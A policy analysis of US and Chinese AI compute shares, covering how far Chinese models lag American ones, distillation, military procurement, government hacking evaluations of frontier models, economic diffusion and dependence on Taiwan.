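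A comparison should also measure every country's share on the same basis. Europe 2031 takes China's share from data on who owns the chips and Europe's from a list of data centres in Europe, then gives the United States most of what remains. An American company's chips in France would therefore count as European, while a Chinese company's chips in Malaysia could count as Chinese.

The most useful figures to publish are the numbers of chips of each model in each country, because readers can then apply their own weights. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman) describes a dataset available as a file that Epoch AI updates daily, although the dataset covers sales by chip designer rather than chips by country. A publisher who can't release counts by model should at least give two national shares, one by arithmetic speed and one by memory bandwidth.

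## Evidence that compute brings better AI models

A country's share of AI compute matters to the balance of power only if compute produces something that a rival with less can't match. The most direct product is a better AI model. Comparing Chinese and American models is a useful test, because Chinese developers have worked with far less compute for several years and anyone can give both countries' models the same questions.

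### What compute does for a model

The errors of language models fall fairly steadily as developers spend more compute on larger models and more data, but each further step of improvement requires multiplying the amount of compute. Developers also use compute to run experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) cites an estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

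Software progress lets a follower match an earlier model with less compute. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Epoch AI. R1, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025, took about a fifth as many. Yet R1 scored 139 to GPT-4's 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale. Because R1 was the better model, the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell more than fivefold in those 22 months, a rate of at least about 2.5-fold a year.

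Training compute is still a poor guide to the quality of any single model. In the same table, xAI's Grok 3 took about 100 times as many operations to train as the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, but scored 139 to DeepSeek's 137, with overlapping confidence intervals.

### The lag that a compute gap implies

Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Suppose two developers have the same software, but one always has *R* times as much compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after *L* years, where *g* to the power *L* equals *R*. Taking natural logarithms gives

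*years behind = ln(ratio of compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)*

The five largest American developers have about 10 times as much compute as the five largest Chinese ones. If hardware grew 3.3-fold a year and software did not improve, the Chinese developers would reach the Americans' current level in ln 10 ÷ ln 3.3, or about 1.9 years. If software efficiency also tripled each year, effective compute would grow 9.9-fold a year and the lag would be about 1 year. Faster progress shortens the lag, but the Chinese developers would still have a tenth of the Americans' compute.

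Estimates of software progress vary. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, cites that figure alongside an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year.

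Other researchers look for models that reach a given score with less training compute than any earlier one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found yearly efficiency gains between 2-fold and 400-fold this way, with a median of about 10-fold, but calls the method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found a median of 16-fold and reached its headline figure by giving subjective weights to different capability levels.

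The table shows the lag in months for a compute ratio of 10 to 1. The three rates of hardware growth are the world stock's recent rate, the earlier trend in chip sales, and the approximate growth of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and 2025.

| Yearly software gain | Hardware grows 2.6-fold | Hardware grows 3.3-fold | Hardware grows 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 23 | 20 |
| 3-fold | 13 | 12 | 11 |
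| 10-fold | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 16-fold | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 60-fold | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The higher software figures are in principle the right ones for this purpose, since a follower cares about how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls, but they are also the least certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the literature, concludes that this compute requirement falls several-fold a year and warns against trusting the exact numbers. It is therefore reasonable to predict that China will lag by about 8 to 12 months.

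The formula also assumes that new software helps small and large developers equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes this. It attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and a better balance between model size and data. If later advances also help more at larger scale, a developer with a tenth of the compute gains less from them, and the lag should be longer than the formula predicts.

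### How far behind Chinese models are

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 2023 to December 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 143 in December 2024. DeepSeek's R1 came close a month later with 139, and an updated R1 reached 142 in May 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 passed o1 with 145 in July, seven months after o1's release.

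The US government runs its own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) used nine tests covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty for each question, assuming that

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))*

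By this measure, DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked similar to American models released two months earlier. CAISI belongs to the same department that administers export controls, so it has a stake in the results. But it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on one science test, which suggests that it ran the model properly. Two of its tests were also non-public, so developers had little chance to train on them.

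The gap was largest on some of the hardest tests. On a non-public test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a mathematics contest, V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. The best models have almost no room left to improve on tests like this contest.

Saturation can make a gap in capability appear to shrink when it hasn't. Suppose that, in CAISI's formula, the leader is always one unit of capability ahead. On a question whose difficulty equals the leader's capability, the leader succeeds 50% of the time and the follower 27%. After both improve by three units, they succeed 95% and 88% of the time. The gap in their success rates has shrunk from 23 percentage points to 7, although the leader is still one unit ahead.

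This is a reason to be cautious about several widely reported percentages for the gap between US and Chinese models. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap on LiveBench, a set of language-model tests, at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3% in October.

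*China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (Business Today, 2026) reports that Stanford HAI's AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% between US and Chinese models in March 2026 and called it "effectively closed". The figure compares scores from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. As with chess ratings, only the difference between two Arena scores has meaning. If the leader has 1,500 points, 2.7% is about 40 points, and the standard chess formula predicts that voters will prefer its answers 56% of the time. If the scale had started 1,000 points higher, the same 40 points would be only 1.6%. The votes are good evidence that many users would hardly notice which country's model they were using, but much weaker evidence about difficult work that voters can't easily judge.

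The choice of test can change a model's estimated lag behind the frontier, even within the same week. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. A pseudonymous analyst, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which agents and short coding tasks account for 58% of the score. On a preliminary ECI score, the same model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

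scaling01 also distinguished how long ago American models had reached K3's level from how long Chinese models would need to reach the best American level. The second question requires a forecast. Extending the Chinese trend suggested that China would match Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations in April, 11 months after its announcement. Extending Moonshot's own steeper trend gave about 8.6 months.

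Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments' AI institutes, gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their choice on the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results show what their developers could do with them rather than what the public can.

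| Measure | Date | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Combined score on many tests | 7 months on average |
| AI Index | March 2026 | Votes on pairs of answers | 2.7% |
| CAISI | April 2026 | Nine tests, two of them non-public | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | LiveBench scores | 6% |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | Mostly agent and coding tasks | 1–2 months |
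| scaling01, ECI | July 2026 | Preliminary combined score | 4–5 months |
| Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | An author's judgement | 6–9 months |

The last row comes from Dan Wang's article in Freedom Frequency, which does not tie the estimate to a particular test. Broad measures that adjust for question difficulty put the lead at roughly four to nine months in 2026, less than most versions of the formula predict.

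### How much compute frontier developers use

Epoch AI estimates how much compute each of five leading American developers had at the end of 2025, including rented chips. The last column shows each median estimate divided by 16 million H100e, Epoch AI's estimate of how much compute was operating worldwide, assuming chips take one quarter to install.

| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | 90% range | Share of working world compute |
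|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| Total | 6,127,000 | | 38% |

The five developers' total is 31% of the 20 million H100e that chip companies had sold by then. If chips took two quarters to install, only about 12 million H100e would have been working, and the developers' share would be about half.

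Much of this compute serves customers. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute to serve users and half for research and development, which left about 870,000 H100e, or 5% of the working world total, for research and training. Outside the five developers, chips run recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and open models that anyone can download. Google has said about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and outside estimates suggest that about half of Meta's was used to choose advertisements and posts in mid-2025.

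These proportions may not last. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their stock each year while the world's stock triples. Their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. If that happened, the American total would indicate the compute behind American models much better than it does now.

### Why the gap is smaller than compute predicts

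Software efficiency triples each year and hardware grows 3.3-fold, so a seven-month lag corresponds to a compute ratio of 3.8 to 1. The actual ratio is about 10 to 1, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 unexplained.

Part of the difference is probably due to timing, because the 10 to 1 ratio is a projection for the end of 2026, while Epoch AI's average covers 2023 to 2025. In early 2024 the five American hyperscalers owned only about 6 times as much compute as Chinese companies, which would imply a lag of between nine and ten months.

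American compute used for other purposes explains less than it first appears to, because the 10 to 1 ratio compares developers, not countries, and so already leaves out advertising and most cloud customers. The ratio may still overstate the American advantage in training, since American developers have more users to serve. If American developers used half their compute for research and training and Chinese developers used three-quarters, the ratio for that work would be 6.7 to 1 and the lag about ten months. The three-quarters is illustrative, because nobody has published a comparable Chinese figure.

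Distillation, or learning from a rival model's outputs, gets around the compute gap more directly. A developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, or uses the stronger model to grade its own model's work, and so benefits from compute that the leader paid for. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai had delayed its GLM-5.5 model partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. The claim comes from an unnamed person but, if true, is good evidence that Z.ai depended on distillation, since the safeguards couldn't otherwise have delayed the model.

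Kimi K3's poor results at hacking are also some evidence that Moonshot distilled American models. The public versions of those models have safeguards against helping with attacks, which would leave fewer answers to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. But Moonshot may simply have given hacking less attention. The benchmarks it published for K3 included no hacking tests.

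Nobody has measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. scaling01 found that Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. Distillation might explain this, but scaling01 notes that it could also be because catching up is easier or because the comparison used the two fastest-improving Chinese companies. Distillation also raises the catch-up rates of software progress that MIRI and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measured, because a distilled model reaches a high score with little training compute of its own. Using the 10-fold or 16-fold rate in the formula and then subtracting further months for distillation would therefore count distillation twice.

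Open publication is a weaker explanation than it sounds, because the formula already assumes that both sides have the same software. Published methods help make that assumption true, but they don't give the follower an advantage. Ideas also travel from China to the United States. *The AI Race Just Got Awkward*, an anonymous blog post (insufferable.dev, 2026), describes how DeepSeek published ways to shrink the working data that a model stores for each conversation. A million tokens took 389 GB in the company's first model and 0.89 GB in V4.1-Flash, about 437 times less. The post accuses Western companies of copying the methods without credit.

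A follower can get ahead on software through efficient engineering, provided the leader doesn't adopt the same methods. The usual example is DeepSeek, which nearly matched Grok 3 with a hundredth of the compute. But this skill may not be specifically Chinese. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open model that took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scored 140 on the ECI. DeepSeek's R1, released seven months earlier, had used 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations and scored 139. The gap in compute between DeepSeek and Grok 3 may therefore be due more to one American company's inefficiency than to a general Chinese advantage.

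DeepSeek's more recent savings are mainly in running models. *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that V4.1 Flash uses a quarter of the fast memory but still struggles with false statements when it works as an agent. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. In 2025, CAISI had found DeepSeek's models behind on both cost and performance. A low price could reflect a low profit margin instead of low compute use, but if the models do need less compute to run, that would free chips for training.

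The comparison of public models understates the gap because it leaves out unreleased American models. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If Chinese developers released their models immediately, a delay of that length would add about six weeks to the measured lag. scaling01 thought that more thorough American safety testing could add about a month.

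The unexplained factor of 2.6 is small enough that distillation, differences in how developers use their compute, and somewhat faster software progress could together account for it, though the evidence does not show how much each contributes. The evidence is consistent with compute mattering a good deal, but with a tenfold advantage giving a lead of less than a year.

### Whether the gap is widening

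Percentage gaps narrowed during 2026, but lags in months did not clearly shrink. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The lag between open and closed models roughly approximates the national gap, because Chinese developers make many of the strongest open models. The average difference between open and closed models since January was 8 ECI points. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would equal about seven months, not four, so points convert only loosely into months.

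On the available figures, the gap in points between the best American and Chinese models has changed little. At the end of 2025, the best American model in Epoch AI's table, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154, and the best Chinese model, Qwen3-Max, scored 145. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. That was about 10 points above scaling01's preliminary score for the Chinese model Kimi K3, though a newer Chinese model may have scored higher by then.

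Even a large change in compute would be hard to detect this way. Assuming threefold software progress, if the developers' compute ratio rose from 10:1 to 15:1, the formula's lag would grow only from 12 months to 14. That two-month increase is smaller than the differences between tests of the same model.

Events in November 2026 may provide a clearer test. *算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (杨, 2026) reports that Chinese developers were releasing new models more slowly and that DeepSeek's users began to run into limits on its chat service on 15 November. Four days later, the American rule on remote access to chips took effect. The Business Times reports that the rule could delay GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, until 2027. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, and claimed that a new design let it match models about three to four times as large. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under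 threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag of Chinese models at up to nine months.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all its foreign compute. A developer's newest model is on average three months old with a six-month cycle and six months old with a 12-month cycle. A 12-month cycle would therefore add three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model came as close to the frontier on release as before. A longer lag in 2027 would not by itself show how much lost compute contributed, because American companies tightened their safeguards against distillation at about the same time.

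## Evidence that compute brings military and economic advantage

American developers are several months ahead in AI models and can run many more copies of them, but it is harder to show that either advantage gives the United States power over other states. No two great powers have fought a war in which one had far more AI, so the evidence comes from what armed forces try to buy, tests of particular tasks, and the history of older technologies.

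### What the Chinese military asks for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes many of its requests to suppliers. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, draws on CSET's analysis of thousands of AI-related requests from a three-year period. Hundreds of them, dated between 2023 and 2026, sought advanced American-designed AI hardware.

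In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested 16 export-controlled Nvidia H100 chips for research on modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. A July 2025 request was for a server with H20 chips to run simulations, possibly of weapons. Another, in July 2024, was for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, or about 1,140 processor cores running for a year, from a supplier that could also provide V100 or A100 chips.

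PLA units have also requested systems built on DeepSeek's models to translate documents, analyse flight paths, control groups of unmanned vehicles, practise cyberattacks and produce propaganda. Chinese developers trained many such models on American chips, so McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing those developers would eventually slow the PLA too.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. The documents show that some units want them anyway, although many requests require domestic technology. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they can't tell how widely the PLA uses American chips or how far it has adopted AI.

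The known orders are small. If each of 300 requests was for 16 H100s, the total would be 4,800 chips, less than 0.3% of the 1.86 million H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate for China at the end of 2025. Secret purchases could be far larger. But even a country with 1% of the world's compute could fill orders of this size many times over, so a fall in China's national share would hardly affect these purchases. It would matter more for the civilian models that the PLA adopts. The American lead in such models is a matter of months, though, and armed forces often take years to bring a new system into service.

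Procurement records are also weak evidence that compute adds fighting power. A supplier may never deliver the servers, a unit may leave them idle, and a working system may not improve a commander's decisions. Exercises that pitted units with such a system against units without it would be much better evidence.

### A hacking test that cost $168

Hacking is easier to study, because testers can build a network and let a model attack it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy has no planted way in.

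AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed. Constantin (2026) gives the times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
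| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks.

The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the models ran with their safeguards off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In the tests on real software and hardware described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. It did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the ratings are evidently a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

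Even so, at $168 each, attacks on 100,000 such networks would cost about $17 million, roughly the price of 670 H100s at $25,000 apiece. Almost any government could afford that, even one with a small share of the world's AI compute. Getting access to the model would be harder, because OpenAI decides who may use GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards.

Open models weaken that barrier after a delay. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the delay had been six to ten months. If it stays at four to seven months, attackers will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra between about January and April 2027, since OpenAI had Astra by September 2026. AISI warns that open models may not repeat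 the largest recent jumps, and Kimi K3's failure on the Chrome exploits lends some support to that warning.

Attackers already use AI for hacking without needing to own a data centre. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen this rise since September. The agency attributes it largely to hacking software that attackers combine with cheap open models or with model access from illegal resellers. According to the FBI, both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent of these tools. The NCSC also said that the attacks exploit familiar weaknesses and are easy to detect, and that ordinary good security practice would stop nearly all of them. These findings are good evidence that access to AI hacking has spread, but they only weakly support the claim that it gives states abilities their own hackers lacked.

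### Where scale counts in hacking

A large stock of compute helps an attacker who wants to try harder against one target or to attack many at once. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, giving them different amounts of compute for an attack. Performance rose with the logarithm of that compute and had not levelled off at the largest amount:

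*progress through the attack ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute spent)*

Under this formula, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of progress, *b*. A state with ten times its rival's compute could get *b* further into each target, or attack ten times as many targets with the same compute on each. It would probably choose the extra targets unless one network was exceptionally valuable.

Some attacks also have a minimum cost. The Decoder reports that no model AISI tested could solve an earlier network, which takes a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's study of open models puts the cost of 100 million tokens with Anthropic's Opus models at $85, which makes that minimum about $25. The Decoder adds that a week-long task takes billions of tokens and that newer models gain more from extra compute, so a state with both the best model and the most chips would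 have an advantage in long operations.

Scale may matter more in defence than in attack, because an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to search all the software it relies on. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that Linux kernel developers fixed more than a thousand in one month. But a patch protects everyone who installs it, including the leading state's rivals.

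Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers about what they let an AI do. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, argued that this imbalance would probably lead to more attacks while automated defences struggled to keep pace (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). If Chismon is right, the leading state's companies could become more vulnerable in the short term, however many chips they own.

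Breaking into networks doesn't necessarily change a government's policy. A state can steal plans or interrupt services, but the victim can usually repair the damage and fix the vulnerability. To coerce a government by hacking, an attacker would have to keep finding new ways in and convince the victim that it could continue to do so.

### Spread through the economy

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), argues that a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use, shifts the balance of power mainly through widespread adoption. He is mainly arguing against the view that a state rises by dominating a fast-growing new industry, a view Rasler and Thompson relied on in their account of naval leadership. In his account, the gains take decades and go to the state that trains enough ordinary engineers to use the technology across the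 economy.

Ding uses three historical cases:

- **Britain in the first industrial revolution.** The usual explanation of Britain's rise emphasises cotton textiles. Ding gives more weight to the gradual spread of iron machinery through many trades, which Britain's large supply of mechanics made possible.
- **The United States before the First World War.** Germany led in chemicals, including synthetic dyes. The United States nevertheless became the leading economy, which Ding credits to machine tools and interchangeable parts, and to the engineers who spread them across manufacturing.
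- **Japan in the late twentieth century.** Japanese companies took large shares of the markets for consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. It didn't, and Ding argues that American businesses made wider use of computers.

Japan's experience is a clear reason for caution about using a share of a chip market to measure power. But an AI compute share differs from Japan's share of memory production because it counts machines companies have installed rather than chips they have sold. It is closer to a count of the computers in offices and factories, which is what Ding thinks mattered.

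Three cases over two centuries can't settle the question, and Japan's slump after 1990 also had causes in banking and property. The theory is about productivity, so it doesn't rule out that a small group with a decisive weapon could shift the balance much faster. Nuclear weapons, for example, affected the balance of power without having to spread through an economy.

In a 2023 article, *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power*, Ding applied the argument to China. China's average world ranking was about 14th on indicators of innovation, but about 47th on indicators of how well it spreads new technology.

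Figures on AI adoption are hard to compare between China and the United States. The China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. Microsoft estimated that about 16% of working-age people in China and 28% in the United States used AI in the second half of that year. It extrapolates from data on its own software, which is probably a poor guide to Chinese habits. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses, and found that just under 10% used AI to produce goods or services in August 2025. China appears ahead or behind depending on which figures one compares, and all of them are more than a year old.

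Sources agree more about China's intentions. The American bank JPMorganChase describes an aggressive Chinese effort to spread AI through the economy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' interest in other kinds of progress to both government policy and the constraints on their industry.

Revenue is good evidence of which AI companies can pay for the next data centre, but poor evidence of how much customers use their models, because prices vary so much. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but Chinese models are often cheaper. In AISI's comparison, 100 million tokens cost $85 with Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If all Chinese revenue came from tokens at GLM-5.2's price and all American revenue from tokens at Opus's price, the Chinese companies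 would be selling about 18% as many tokens as the American ones. At V4-Pro's price, they would be selling about seven times as many.

### Running AI widely takes compute

The main reply to Ding's argument, as it applies here, is that compute limits how far AI can spread. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to remote employees and argues that an economy can deploy only as many as its chips can run:

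*AI workers = compute available for running models ÷ compute per worker*

RAND estimated that the United States has roughly ten times as much compute as China, so it could run about ten times as many AI workers if each needed the same amount of compute. If Chinese models needed half as much compute for the same work, the ratio would be 5 to 1. The American lead is larger per person, because China has about four times as many people. Counting compute by where it is located, a lead of 7 to 1 becomes nearly 30 to 1 per person.

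This reply holds only if compute is what limits adoption. More chips in a country won't lead a factory to use more AI if the factory has no engineers to redesign its production line or doesn't trust a model's output. CAICT found that workloads varied widely between Chinese AI data centres, which suggests that some of China's compute lacked users in 2025. But DeepSeek's users began to run into limits in November 2026. Both problems can exist at once, because idle chips in a provincial data centre may be too old, too few or too hard to program for DeepSeek to use.

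Ten times as many AI workers would also produce less than ten times the benefit. Companies will presumably give the first AI workers the most valuable jobs, and some jobs will still have to wait for people, laboratories or permits. Ding and RAND may both be right at different times, if skills limit adoption early on and compute limits it once companies know what they want to do with AI.

### Dependence on Taiwan

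The United States hosts most of the world's AI compute but relies on Taiwan for new chips. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a US-China war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output, and would severely restrict the supply of logic chips, which do the calculating.

If Taiwan stopped exporting chips, those already installed elsewhere would keep working. Suppose the world has 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, with 36 million in the United States and 5 million in China, and Taiwan then exports nothing for a year. If only Huawei fills any of the gap, adding at most about 1.3 million H100e, the American lead falls from 7.2 to 1 to about 5.7 to 1. The effect on growth is larger, because at the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year the United States would have added about 58 million H100e in that time and China about 8 million. A war that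 cut off Taiwan's exports would therefore stop the American build-up without bringing China close to parity.

China's wider economy may suffer more from a shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the American economy. The estimate uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. They reveal indirect dependence. If an imaginary carmaker spends 1% of its costs on chips and 20% on electronic parts, and chips make up 15% of the cost of those parts, then

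*exposure = 1% + (20% × 15%) = 4%*

With a similar method, *Hidden Exposure* (Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos, 2023) found that American dependence on foreign suppliers, and on China in particular, was much larger than ordinary trade data suggest. Epoch AI's figure of 2.7 covers chips in general, including those in cars and washing machines, so it doesn't measure how much AI compute each country would lose. It does suggest that a war that cut off Taiwan's factories would seriously harm China.

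The United States also has weak points in its chip supply. According to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. A small percentage can understate the dependence, because a factory may have to stop if it lacks a single cheap material. In *Chained to China* (2025), the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, reports that the United States also relies on Chinese circuit boards and expects it to rely on China for older types of chip. If either country cut off the other's supplies, it could expect retaliation.

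### Attacks on data centres

Iran's attack on Amazon's data centres in the Emirates in March 2026 showed that a state with little AI compute can strike the AI compute of a state with much more. The attack may not have destroyed many AI chips, since no cloud region in the Emirates offered them in October 2023, though Amazon could have installed some later. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* expects data centres to attract more attention from adversaries who want to harm their rivals.

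The cooling equipment and substations that let analysts count data centres from satellites also make the data centres easy to find and disable. An attacker can stop the chips from running by cutting off their power or cooling, without hitting the chips themselves.

How much a country would lose depends on how widely it has spread its compute. Even Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million H100e, has only 3% of the 36 million assumed above for the United States. Losing it would be a disaster for SpaceXAI but would reduce the national total only slightly. The Emirates plan to put most of their compute on one campus, so a single successful strike could remove most of their share. Sites in the Gulf are also within range of Iranian missiles, unlike Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

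The war also had economic effects on compute. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes, probably would not derail the expansion of AI compute, but could slow data centre construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

### Private owners

The five American hyperscalers that own about 71% of the world's AI compute use it mostly to earn money. The American government can buy their services, regulate them and, under the Defense Production Act of 1950, require them to put certain government orders first, but these powers fall far short of direct control over the chips. Chinese law gives the state broader powers over companies, although the PLA's published requests show that it often buys AI on the market.

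If power depends on the compute that a government can direct in a crisis, the ownership shares need an adjustment. With smuggled chips included, the five American companies own about eight times as much as Chinese companies do, so

*lead in compute under state direction = 8 × (fraction Washington can direct ÷ fraction Beijing can direct)*

If the US government could direct 5% of the five companies' compute and the Chinese government 40% of what Chinese companies own, they would control equal amounts of compute. Nobody knows the true fractions, and they would probably change in a war. The adjustment also matters less if the most useful military tasks need as little compute as the Zero Energy test, because a government would then need one developer's cooperation rather than a large fraction of the country's chips. The British government's AISI tested an unreleased American model with its safeguards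 off, and this did not depend on Britain's share of world compute.

### Nuclear deterrence

A state that can destroy its enemy's cities after absorbing a first strike can refuse demands from a much stronger opponent. China had at least 600 nuclear warheads in January 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals but hosts too few AI chips to appear separately in the main estimates of compute shares.

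AI could weaken this protection by helping a state to find its enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, but it would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and the attacker's chance of destroying each one is independent of the others:

*chance of destroying all 100 = (chance of destroying one)¹⁰⁰*

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
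|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even at 99%, the attacker would more likely than not face retaliation. More compute might help the attacker analyse images and sonar recordings, but it would still need satellites and sensors to collect them and weapons to act on them. The defender can also respond by building more launchers or hiding them better.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that launchers survive or fail independently of one another. A cyberattack on the network that carries launch orders could disable many launchers at once, so having a large number of them would offer little protection. But the attacker would have to rely on a method it could never fully test in advance, and would risk its own cities if the method failed. Fear of such an attack could still be dangerous, because a government that doubts it could retaliate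 has a reason to launch early.

Nuclear weapons also protect only what a government would plausibly risk destruction to defend. They can deter an invasion, but they are unlikely to deter the theft of industrial secrets or prevent the loss of export markets to companies with more AI workers. A state with most of the world's AI compute might therefore gain great economic influence over a nuclear-armed rival but still be unable to dictate to it on matters of survival.

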